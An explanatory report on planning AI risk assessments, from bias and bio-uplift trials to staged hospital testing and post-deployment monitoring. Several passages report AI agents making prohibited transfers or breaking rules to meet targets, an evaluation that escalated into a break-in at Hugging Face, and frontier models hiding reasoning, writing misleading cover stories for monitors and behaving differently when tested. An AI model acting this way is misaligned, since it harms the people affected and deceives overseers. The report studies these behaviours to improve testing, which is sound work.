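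The protocol offers two scales for likelihood, and the interviewee's choice between them can change how risks are ranked. A harm is "very low" on one scale if it occurs less than once in 1,000 uses, and "very high" on the other if it occurs more than 100 times a year. The shoe shop handles 240,000 refund requests a year, so a harm that occurs once in 2,000 requests happens 120 times a year and is "very low" on the first scale but "very high" on the second. A busy service should probably use the yearly scale, or at least convert its answers to yearly figures and check whether the ratings change.

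The template for the final report includes only the shortened list of concerns, so a team should also keep the full list, with a reason for each risk it dropped. Otherwise a later reader can't tell whether the assessors judged a risk minor or never thought of it.

An interview suits a buyer such as the head of customer service, who knows her business and can spare a few meetings. A general-purpose model has no single customer to interview, so a catalogue is more useful to its developer. Both procedures rely on people's estimates, and one of the studies below shows how wrong experts' estimates can be.

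### The properties that decide the method

A checker can find some harms in a single output, such as a chatbot giving the wrong voting date. The checker can find others only by comparing outputs. Each of the refund agent's refusals might look defensible, even if the agent refuses customers with foreign names more often than others with the same complaint.

If a harm requires an adversary, ordinary requests will seldom trigger it, so the plan needs red teaming. If a harm depends on what a person does with the output, the assessors need human participants, and usually a comparison group who work without the system, because people also make mistakes and pick up skills without AI. If the harm builds up slowly, the participants have to use the system for weeks or months.

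To test for rare harms, assessors need very large samples or a deliberate search for the conditions that make those harms more likely. If it would be dangerous to let a harm happen even once, they have to test a safer substitute.

Most risks have several of these properties. Biological misuse needs an adversary, works through a person's actions, would be rare, and is too dangerous to test directly. This partly explains why good tests of it are so expensive.

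| Risk | Main method | Comparison | People needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information | Check a sample of answers against known facts | The source people would otherwise use | Checkers who know the subject | Does not show whether readers believe the errors |
| Unequal treatment of groups | Send matched requests, then compare outcomes for real users | The same request from another group | Statisticians and people from the groups affected | Matched requests miss bias that enters when staff use the output |
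| Help with biological misuse | Randomised trial on safe substitute tasks | Novices with the internet but no AI | Novices, safety staff and scorers who don't know who had AI | Few participants finish, and the real task differs |
| Emotional dependence | Randomised trial over weeks or months, with a follow-up | People given another daily activity | Ordinary users and psychologists | Volunteers may differ from the people most at risk |
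| Harmful actions by agents | Simulated workplace that records every action | The same task without tools, or with different safeguards | Engineers and staff who know which actions do harm | The simulation may leave out what causes trouble in real use |

### False information and unequal treatment

The test of seven AI services before the US midterm elections suits the risk of false information well. Chatbots give false answers to ordinary questions, so the researchers did not need testers to act as adversaries, and the errors were common enough to count.

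That test compared the services with one another, but an election office deciding whether to recommend them also needs to know how often voters get wrong answers now. A chatbot that errs 14 per cent of the time, as the services did on voting logistics, is slightly worse than telephone staff who give outdated answers to 10 per cent of callers, but much worse than staff who err 1 per cent of the time. If the office is worried about campaigners using a chatbot to write false stories, it should measure how readily the system helps them, because the accuracy of its answers to ordinary voters has little bearing on that.

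In the same election test, the services failed to answer more than twice as often in Spanish as in English, a small example of unequal treatment. Because the questions were matched, the gap is unlikely to come from Spanish speakers asking harder ones. But four questions for voters in three states are too few to show how the services treat Spanish speakers generally.

Matched requests also test only part of the problem. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of unfairness: the model's outputs, the decisions that organisations make with them, and the effects on society as these decisions accumulate. Its example is speech recognition that makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. If a court uses it to produce transcripts, the mistakes can enter the official record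 and affect judgments. Over many cases, they could reduce a whole group's access to justice.

In the hiring example, suppose the tool passes 30 per cent of applicants from one group and 27 per cent from another. The lower rate is 90 per cent of the higher, which would satisfy a rule requiring at least 80 per cent. But if recruiters then interview half of the applicants who passed from the first group and a third of those from the second, 15 per cent of the first group and 9 per cent of the second get an interview. The ratio is now 60 per cent, and a test of the tool alone would have missed the drop.

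Raman and colleagues decline to set such a fixed rule for general-purpose AI, because what counts as fair depends on how a system is used, and nobody knows all the uses in advance. They recommend instead that providers disclose whom they supply and that organisations test the systems they use in their own setting. This division of labour is reasonable, but they did not try it out. A buyer such as the hospital group knows how it will use the system and still has to choose a limit.

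### Help with biological misuse

Researchers most often use "uplift" to mean a change in people's capability or performance caused by access to AI, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). Measuring it requires two groups, one with access to AI and one without.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to leading language models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results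 didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. After seeing the data, the researchers fitted a model that pooled all the tasks. The estimated success rate with AI was about 1.4 times the rate without it, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

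AI may still have made a difference in this trial. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results do make a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but the models date from mid-2025 and far more capable ones have appeared since.

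The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey in which 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate forecasts) predicted the trial's results. Hong and colleagues report that the forecast completion rates were 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Forecasters overestimated both how many novices would succeed unaided and how much AI would help. A team that ranks risks by expert judgement relies on the same kind of estimate.

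The trial cost $1.9 million and took the full attention of four people for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to one of the people behind it in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Smaller trials are more common. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes two earlier laboratory studies, one with eight participants and one with ten.

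Developers still run small trials because they have to decide on a release quickly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either an unreleased version of Beam or Kimi K3, another AI model. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and the report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. But because the trial only compared one model with another, it can at best show whether Beam adds to the danger from Kimi K3. To learn how much either model helps, the developer would need a third group working without AI and enough participants to detect a real difference.

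### Emotional dependence after long use

Reading one conversation is not enough to detect emotional dependence. The same warm reply may comfort one user and encourage another to stop seeing friends, and that withdrawal may take months.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial in which 183 people either chatted with Replika, a companion chatbot, or played word games every day for 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the groups showed no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Within the chatbot group, people who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people.

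The choice of comparison group mattered. When the researchers followed up four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. If they had studied only chatbot users, they might have taken continued use as a sign of dependence, but people may keep doing anything pleasant that they have done every day for three weeks.

Three weeks is a short time to become dependent, though, and people who agree to use a chatbot for a study may differ from those who seek one out at a bad moment in their lives. Researchers can avoid both problems by recruiting existing users and asking a randomly chosen group of them to stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a trial of this kind, in which stopping reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. The hours they spent with AI each day made no detectable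 difference. But the researchers couldn't randomize how long people had held an account, and early adopters may differ in other ways, so this result is weaker evidence about the effect of long use than it first appears.

Loneliness is also an incomplete indicator of dependence. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes earlier research that identified "satisfied dependents", companion chatbot users who reported both less loneliness and more problematic use. An assessment that measured only loneliness would count them as successes. Assessors should also find out whether people have trouble stopping, and how they cope when the company changes or withdraws the chatbot, which caused some Replika users intense feelings of loss.

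### Harmful actions by agents

An agent can describe the rules correctly and then break them, so assessors need to record its actions as well as its words. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which two language models were given 1,500 generated scenarios, with the same prompts and policies in two conditions. In one, the model could only write text. In the other, it could use tools to make transfers, including some that the policy prohibited.

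Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the policy in the text-only condition. With tools, it made or attempted prohibited transfers in 63 per cent of ordinary scenarios, 82 per cent of complex ones and 85 per cent of ambiguous ones. Both models are well behind current agents, so these rates are a poor guide to products now on sale. The text-only condition also measured bad advice, while the tool condition measured bad transfers, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of adding tools. But the experiment is good evidence that a text-only test can miss the problem entirely.

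Those rates include failed attempts, whereas *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only harmful actions that an agent carried out. Suppose the shoe shop's agent attempts 100 wrongful payments and the payment software blocks 95. The head of customer service mainly needs to know about the five that went through, since they cost her money. Her supplier needs to know about all 100, because the agent may later run with weaker payment software.

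Actions that look harmless individually can also cause harm together. Reading a customer's file and sending an email may both be part of an agent's job, but emailing the file to a stranger breaches the customer's privacy. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, therefore separately measures harm that arises from a series of actions that each look benign. It also records how often an agent raises a safety concern only after the damage is done, which a simple count of refusals might score as good behaviour.

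Red teaming alone would not be enough here, because an agent can do harm without an adversary. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives agents ordinary instructions and pressure to reach a performance target, then tests whether they break rules they understand in order to reach it. The shop could similarly tell its agent to close every chat within three minutes and see whether it starts skipping the fraud check.

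### Proxy tasks

Asking novices to build a dangerous virus to find out whether AI helps them would be irresponsible, so Hong and colleagues used proxy tasks, which are safer or cheaper tasks that stand in for the one of interest. Security testers also use a proxy when they let a model attack a simulated network, and NIST used proxies in a pilot test of AI applications.

Two proxies for the same danger can give very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied 57 novices working on biology problems at a computer. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Hong and colleagues found no significant improvement from AI in laboratory work. The two studies used models of about the same generation, so progress in AI does not explain the gap. The more likely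 reason is that computer tasks don't test physical skill. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Before a proxy result can support a decision, assessors have to show that the proxy includes whatever makes the real task hard. If novices usually fail because they can't handle cells in the lab, a written exam about cells is a poor proxy, however difficult its questions. The participants should also resemble the people in the threat scenario. Many biology benchmarks use questions that experts wrote in technical language, but Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer.

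Assessors also need to know whether the proxy is easier or harder than the real task. If it covers only one necessary step, failure is reassuring, because a model that can't do the step can't do the whole task. Success is much weaker evidence that the model can do the whole task. Developers could once argue that their models were safe because they scored below experts on biology benchmarks. According to METR's post, this argument no longer works because models now beat experts on most of these tests. OpenAI's o3, for instance, outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

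The laboratory tasks were easier than real misuse in some ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did each step as a separate task. But a determined person might have more than eight weeks, or might learn to use the models better than participants who had four hours of training. The researchers switched off the safety filters that companies add to their products, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

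The best evidence for a proxy is that its results agree with those of a more direct test. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a benchmark for whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, argues that human trials are too slow, expensive and ethically limited to replace tests of models. METR's post proposes using human trials to check the cheaper tests, with a trial perhaps every six months and benchmarks for each new model in between. This would work only where a company can still tighten its safeguards after release, which it cannot do once it has published a model for anyone to download.

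### Do frontier models need their own guidance?

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a nonprofit that the AI industry supports, raised this question in its comments on NIST's outline for a testing standard. It asked NIST to add an appendix with separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI. (The Forum also helped to fund the laboratory trial, without authority over its design.)

The Forum contrasts such models with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. Because the program has one kind of input and output, specialists understand its risks and can write requirements for it fairly easily. A general-purpose model accepts almost any input, and nobody can list in advance everything it can do. Some of the possible harms, especially in biology and cybersecurity, could also be fast, widespread and irreversible. The Forum therefore wants more work on attack scenarios before anyone designs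 a test, with help from experts who have laboratory experience. It also wants assessors to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) support part of this case in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They find that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. But they also warn that new safety practices at frontier companies sometimes conflict with established risk management. This is a reason to be cautious about the Forum's suggestion that NIST draw on the Forum's own technical reports, which describe its members' practices.

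NIST has preferred a common framework with additions. According to Irigoyen and colleagues, its AI Risk Management Framework gives organisations in every sector the same four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and a supplementary profile covers risks that are unique to generative AI or made worse by it. This helps a buyer such as the hospital group, which can use one process for its hiring tool whether or not the vendor built it on a frontier model.

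The two positions are closer than they sound, because the Forum wants its appendix to extend existing standards, not displace them, and NIST already publishes supplements. They still disagree about what should trigger extra guidance. If the trigger is the type of model, a hospital's scheduling assistant might be assessed for biological weapons risks because it runs on a general-purpose model, while a specialised biology model could be exempt. It makes more sense to tie the extra tests to the risk. The Forum's strongest point still stands, because somebody has to search a general-purpose model for unexpected abilities before anyone knows which risks it poses. The developer is best placed to do that, and its customers can then concentrate on the risks in their own use.

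### A good test of the wrong risk

Wisakanto and colleagues say that a rough answer to the right question is often more useful than "an excellent answer to the wrong question". The laboratory trial was careful and independent, but as METR says in its post, it directly addressed only whether novices could use AI to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do. A government worried about AI helping a team of trained scientists to develop something new would learn little about that from the trial. A trial with such scientists would be harder to run, since experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. Assessors are therefore tempted to test novices again and treat the result as an answer about experts.

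Similarly, suppose the shoe shop spends its whole budget checking 5,000 of its agent's messages for false statements, and finds ten. The sample is random, the checkers agree, and the error rate of 0.2 per cent is correct. But the agent will send a refund to any bank card a customer names, so a thief with somebody else's order number can collect the money. Checking 50,000 messages would give a more precise error rate but would not reveal this flaw. Before paying for any test, the head of customer service should write down which result would make her keep staff approval. If she can't think of one, she should spend the money on testing for a different risk.

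## How nearness to deployment changes the plan

Assessors who have chosen a risk still have to decide when to test for it. The same risk needs different evidence at different times because four things change as a system approaches deployment (real use inside or outside the developer's organisation). The developers stop altering the system, so a test result still applies a month later. The assessors learn who will use the system and where. Its errors begin to have consequences for people. Real cases become available and replace the examples the team wrote or borrowed.

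Early tests therefore favour control, speed and diagnosis. An engineer who rewrites a prompt five times a day needs to rerun identical cases in minutes and see exactly where the output went wrong. Late tests, such as the field tests in NIST's pilot, favour realism and independent judgement. A medical director deciding whether to let a system into patient care needs to know how it performs on a busy ward, preferably from people who didn't build it. It is hard to combine realism with control and diagnosis, because nobody can rerun a shift on that ward to find out whether the software or a tired doctor caused a mistake.

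### One assistant at four stages

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge letter telling the patient's family doctor what happened and which medicines to continue. Suppose a hospital that discharges 2,000 patients a month wants a language model to draft these letters. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) uses the same task as an example and treats accuracy as the main risk, since a draft may invent or omit facts. Omitting an allergy could also harm the patient, and a muddled timeline could slow the doctor checking the draft.

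The hospital counts an error as serious if a wrong or missing medicine, dose or allergy could harm the patient. The assistant goes through four stages, including silent running, when it works on live cases but its output doesn't affect them.

| Element | Prototype on old records | Silent running | Supervised live use | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find faults and fix them | Decide whether doctors may see the drafts | Decide whether to offer drafts on every ward without a second check | Decide whether to keep, update or withdraw the assistant |
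| Scope | Changing versions, on 300 past stays that include many hard cases | One fixed version, on every discharge from two wards | The same version plus the doctors who edit its drafts | All wards, later versions and unplanned uses |
| Requirements | Provisional: every draft lists allergies and current medicines | Fewer than 5 in 100 drafts contain a serious error | Signed letters contain no more serious errors than doctors' own | The error rate stays near the level in the trial |
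| Guidance | Engineers label the cause of each fault | Checkers grade letters without knowing who wrote them | Doctors know when to discard a draft, and named staff can stop the trial | Staff know how to report errors and who can switch the assistant off |
| Methods | Automatic checks, and doctors' reading of failed drafts | Comparison of drafts with the letters doctors wrote | Randomised trial with a check of every signed letter | Random monthly sample, error reports and logs |
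| Resources | Engineers and a part-time doctor | Read-only access to live records, and independent checkers | Training, and a pharmacist's time | A permanent budget for checking |

When the engineers test on old records, they can pick patients with 15 medicines and run each new version on them. This finds faults quickly, but the error rate on these hard cases is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary ones. Old records may also contain information the assistant wouldn't have in real use, such as test results that arrived after the patient went home, or even the doctor's own discharge letter, which the assistant could copy.

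In silent running, the assistant must write its draft when the doctor does, from whatever notes exist then. The engineers stop changing the assistant, because otherwise the month's result would be an average of several versions. Checkers from outside the team grade the drafts, since the purpose is now to decide whether doctors may see them. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues report that two physicians' ratings on the same task commonly diverge by 30 to 40 per cent or more, so the hospital should give its checkers worked examples of serious errors and have a third person settle disagreements.

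Suppose the checkers find serious errors in 4 of every 100 drafts and in 2 of every 100 letters that doctors wrote. The drafts meet the requirement for this stage, but the hospital still can't tell whether the assistant would make its letters better or worse, because nobody has seen what doctors do with a draft. If they correct three-quarters of the serious errors, 1 letter in 100 will go out with a serious error, which is half the present rate. If they skim the drafts and correct only a quarter, 3 in 100 will, which is one and a half times the present rate.

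That is why the requirement for supervised use applies to the signed letter. The hospital chooses half the patients at random to get a letter based on a draft, and doctors write the other patients' letters as before, so that a bad month affects both groups. A pharmacist reads every signed letter before it is sent, to protect patients and to count the errors that doctors missed. Doctors may read more carefully because they know someone is counting, or less carefully because they know the pharmacist will catch their mistakes. The result may therefore change when the trial ends.

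At this stage, exposing fewer patients to the assistant means taking longer to collect enough data. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 2 serious errors per 100 letters to 1, the hospital needs about 4,600 letters. Two wards that together discharge 400 patients a month would take nearly a year to produce that many. The whole hospital would take ten weeks, but far more patients would be exposed to an assistant that nobody has yet tried in live use. The hospital could start on two wards and add others if the first few hundred letters show no alarming problems. Pharmacists would also need about 460 hours to check all the letters, at six minutes each.

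In routine use, the pharmacist goes back to other work and the assistant reaches doctors who had no part in the trial. Checkers can no longer read every letter, so they read 200 a month, chosen at random. If the trial found 1 serious error per 100 letters, they should expect about two in each sample. The hospital might investigate whenever they find six or more. If the error rate stayed the same, chance would trigger an investigation about once in five years. If the rate tripled, there would be about an 80 per cent chance of an investigation within two months. At ten minutes a letter, the checking takes about 33 hours a month for as long as the hospital uses the assistant, and a budget that ends at launch can easily leave this out.

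### Developmental and operational testing in defence

The US Department of Defense has long divided its testing in a similar way. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, describes the two main kinds. Contractors and the government carry out developmental testing to get feedback on a design before initial production or deployment. Only the government carries out operational testing, which evaluates whether the system is effective and suitable under realistic conditions before full production or deployment.

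A developmental test of a drone that identifies vehicles might measure how often the software mistakes a lorry for a tank. An operational test would give the drone to soldiers who have to find tanks in a dust storm while someone jams their radio. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, recommends that programme offices work with testers and operators to keep revising the technical measures, because these may not match performance in operation.

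DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual that took effect that December, sets the rules for operational tests of AI-enabled systems. Developers and testers share one test set so that both measure the model in the same way. The testers also keep an independent test set to themselves. It has no cases in common with the data the developers used, and it has to include unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs. As with the shoe shop's fresh cases, a developer who has tuned a model to the shared set gains no advantage on this one. Testers also have to evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and react in time.

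The manual concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. It would therefore not cover a military version of the discharge assistant, such as a language model that drafts intelligence summaries. This gap matters because DoD already works with such systems. According to GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, DoD had reported 378 uses of AI by February, and the cases the auditors examined included AI agents.

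DoD's guidebook for developmental testing, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), recommends testing early how people work with the system and whether their trust in it matches its abilities, to avoid costly rework. Such testing guidance is generally not binding, as GAO points out, so a programme in a hurry can ignore it.

GAO also criticises the traditional sequence, in which many programmes develop weapons slowly, one step after another, and discover serious faults only in late tests. It recommends involving testers from the start, gathering users' opinions throughout, and using integrated testing, in which developmental and operational testers plan together and share data. DOT&E, the office that oversees operational tests, agrees in part. Its *2025 Annual Report* calls for evaluations to use performance data from every phase of a system's life.

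Sharing data saves time, but if developers see everything the operational testers plan to use, the final test becomes another developmental test. To avoid this, the testers can withhold the independent test set while the two groups share the rest of their data. The hospital could likewise let its supplier see most of the graded letters and keep a few hundred back.

Integrated testing still needs somebody independent to do the withholding, and DoD has been reducing oversight. According to GAO, the Secretary of Defense ordered the operational test office in May 2025 to cut civilian staff and drop any functions that the law doesn't require. In November, he told the department to reduce test oversight so that it could field weapons faster. A separate office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles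 to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). GAO also reports that, as of March 2026, DoD planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year.

### Phases of testing in medicine

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, divide testing in health care into three phases: development of the base model, development of a product, and monitoring after deployment. Each phase uses three methods. Closed-question benchmarks, such as medical licensing exams, are cheap and repeatable, but they leave out most of what makes real cases difficult, and the questions may have leaked into the training data. A second language model can grade thousands of free-text answers against a rubric, but it tends to give higher scores to long answers and to answers like its own. Human experts give the most trustworthy judgements, but they are slow and often disagree.

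All three methods stay in use throughout, but they test different things at different stages. For the base model behind the discharge assistant, exam questions can test whether it can identify dangerous drug interactions. Once the product exists, a grading model can compare 10,000 drafts with the patients' records and send the doubtful ones to doctors. Experts can also red-team the assistant, for example by pretending to be a senior doctor. As release approaches, developers move on to silent trials, clinical pilots or staged rollouts.

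The paper recommends that clinicians and developers agree on numerical pass marks for each phase, based on the product's clinical risk. This makes sense because an invented allergy is less dangerous in a draft that a doctor will check than in advice that goes straight to a patient. But the paper gives no sample pass marks and doesn't test whether hospitals that follow its framework choose better products. Google also develops medical AI, so a hospital should treat the paper as a guide to methods and set its own pass marks.

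### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on what late testing can add comes from breast cancer screening. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to this double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (Springer Medicine). The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images.

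As an early safety check, the researchers decided in advance that screening with AI should find more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women, and they checked this after about 80,000 women had joined the trial. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the standard group. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44 per cent fewer than the 83,231 in the standard group.

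Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that a programme works better, because some of the extra ones may be slow-growing. The main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. These are often aggressive. Because AI saves so much work, the researchers required only that it not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20 per cent, a limit they set in advance.

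The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76, a ratio of 0.88. The plausible range for that ratio was 0.65 to 1.18, so AI passed narrowly. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12 per cent reduction, which is more than the trial established, since the range also includes an 18 per cent increase. The evidence on detection was stronger. Radiologists found 80.5 per cent of the cancers at screening with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, with no increase in false alarms.

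In raw counts, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group (338 against 262), but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Most of the extra cancers would probably not have become apparent within two years, so AI may have found them early enough to help, or some might never have caused harm. The researchers want to study later screening rounds, which should help to settle this.

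A test on old images could not have replaced this trial, because only a live trial can measure how radiologists react to the software's scores. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran Transpara, the software used in Sweden, on 117,709 old examinations from Norway. The older of the two versions they tested gave the top score to 90 of the 200 examinations that came before an interval cancer. But it gave the same score to about one examination in ten overall, and radiologists had found cancer at screening in only about 5 per cent of those. In live use, a radiologist has to dismiss most of the top scores and may dismiss the wrong ones, so the result does not show that AI could prevent nearly half of these interval cancers. A radiologist who reads a low-scoring image alone may also read it less carefully.

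Although the trial was large, it took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, as ecancer notes. A hospital where trainees read many of the images would still need its own supervised stage.

### Frontier models and internal use

Developers use their most advanced models inside the company before releasing them, so assessors who treat a frontier model's public release as the moment of deployment, as they often do, are too late. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It also says that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated that attack in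 August 2026 and found that it began during an evaluation of OpenAI agents' cybersecurity skills. Even testing a model can cause harm if the model can act on real computers, so some safeguards have to be in place before the first test.

In November 2026, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies and give outsiders access only through more limited products. Others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also told her they feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility starts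 in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even when that hurts its own interests.

Anthropic is right that keeping a model internal gives only limited protection. It would stop strangers from misusing the model directly, but an agent that writes a company's code or runs its experiments could still damage the company's systems or weaken its safeguards, and the damage could spread outside. Keeping the model secret would also leave most of the testing to assessors inside the company, because outside researchers would have nothing to examine.

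In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) suggest a better schedule. Developers would repeatedly sort each system into a category by the harm it might cause, with the response to each category fixed in advance. They would start before the main training run, using an estimate of what the model will be able to do, and continue after deployment. A company could also require a new assessment whenever it gives a model more power internally, for instance when an agent that used to suggest changes to code gets permission to make them. That assessment could begin with a trial in which the agent proposes changes and engineers compare them with their own before anyone applies them.

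### What tests before deployment miss

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) that many of the most important behaviours of AI systems emerge only after deployment. People find uses that nobody planned. At the hospital, a doctor might discover that the discharge assistant also writes good letters to patients' relatives, though nobody has checked what those letters reveal about the patient. Conditions may also change, for example if the hospital switches to a new brand of a common drug or opens a ward for patients unlike any in the old records.

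Users also change as they get to know a system. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues point out that people's prompts and expectations keep changing well after they have learned the basics. A doctor who has seen 500 good drafts may stop checking the list of medicines. In the discharge example, the assistant's error rate could stay at 4 in 100 while the rate in signed letters rose from 1 to 3 in 100, and a test of the model alone would not detect the increase.

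Some systems also behave differently when they are being tested. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model might learn similar behaviour in training if it is rewarded for passing tests. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Her article is evidence that researchers have seen the problem, but her sources were anonymous and did not say how common it is.

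The more often an agent recognises tests, the more its test results can understate the risk. Suppose an agent breaks a safety rule in 2 per cent of tasks that it takes to be real, and never in tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises half the tests, the assessors will measure a rate of 1 per cent. If it recognises 90 per cent of them, they will measure 0.2 per cent, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

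Assessors can reduce this error by making tests harder to tell from real work, for example by using past tasks in their original form, including typing mistakes and irrelevant attachments. They can also compare test results with results from silent running, as the shoe shop can with its live requests. However, an agent may notice during silent running that its actions have no effect and behave as it does in a test.

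### Making later failures countable

Monitoring can catch what earlier tests missed, provided the hospital prepares for it before launch. Suppose that after a year, staff have reported 12 serious errors on the surgical ward and 4 on the children's ward. If the surgical ward sent 6,000 letters and the children's ward sent 1,000, the children's ward had the higher rate of reported errors, at 4 per 1,000 letters against 2. If a pharmacist reads every surgical letter while nobody rereads those from the children's ward, the true difference is probably larger.

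*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* describes the same problem with self-driving cars. US regulators collect crash reports, but the counts don't include how far the cars drove, and several reports may describe one crash. California also collected figures on how often permit-holders' test cars had to hand over control. Companies chose their own routes and conditions, so a low figure might only mean quiet roads. A better study compared the crash record of Waymo's driverless taxis over 7.14 million miles with benchmarks for human drivers. The study relied on Waymo's detailed mileage records, so outsiders depend on the company for the data.

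For each discharge, the hospital should therefore store the draft, the signed letter, the ward and the assistant's version, and record whether the doctor used the draft. These records give the total number of letters, which is needed to calculate an error rate, and the doctors' edits show which errors they catch. The hospital also needs to measure the error rate in doctors' own letters before launch, because a year later few doctors will still be writing letters without a draft, and those who do may not be typical.

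As with the chatbots' answers on voting, everyone has to agree in advance on what counts as a failure. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often. The developer replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. Both could cite the same data because they defined fairness differently.

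Complaints alone are a poor way of finding errors, because a family doctor who receives a letter with the wrong dose may correct it without telling the hospital. The random monthly sample doesn't depend on anyone complaining, but it will miss very rare errors, so the hospital should also give family doctors an easy way to report a mistake. Linking letters to what later happened to patients would be better still, though Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn that privacy rules and separate record systems make this difficult.

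Finally, someone must be able to act on the results. DoD's manual asks testers to support automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The hospital can do the same only if its contract requires the supplier to keep the old version available and doctors can still write the letters themselves.

### When to assess again

DoD's manual also requires programme managers to define, in a system's maintenance plan, what will trigger new tests after deployment. If the hospital does this before launch, nobody has to argue for a delay while a supplier waits to install an update.

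| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New version | The supplier replaces the model | Run both versions on the same old records, then run the new one silently |
| New data | The hospital changes its record software | Silent running on the affected wards |
| New users or uses | Doctors start writing to relatives | The list of risks, then supervised use |
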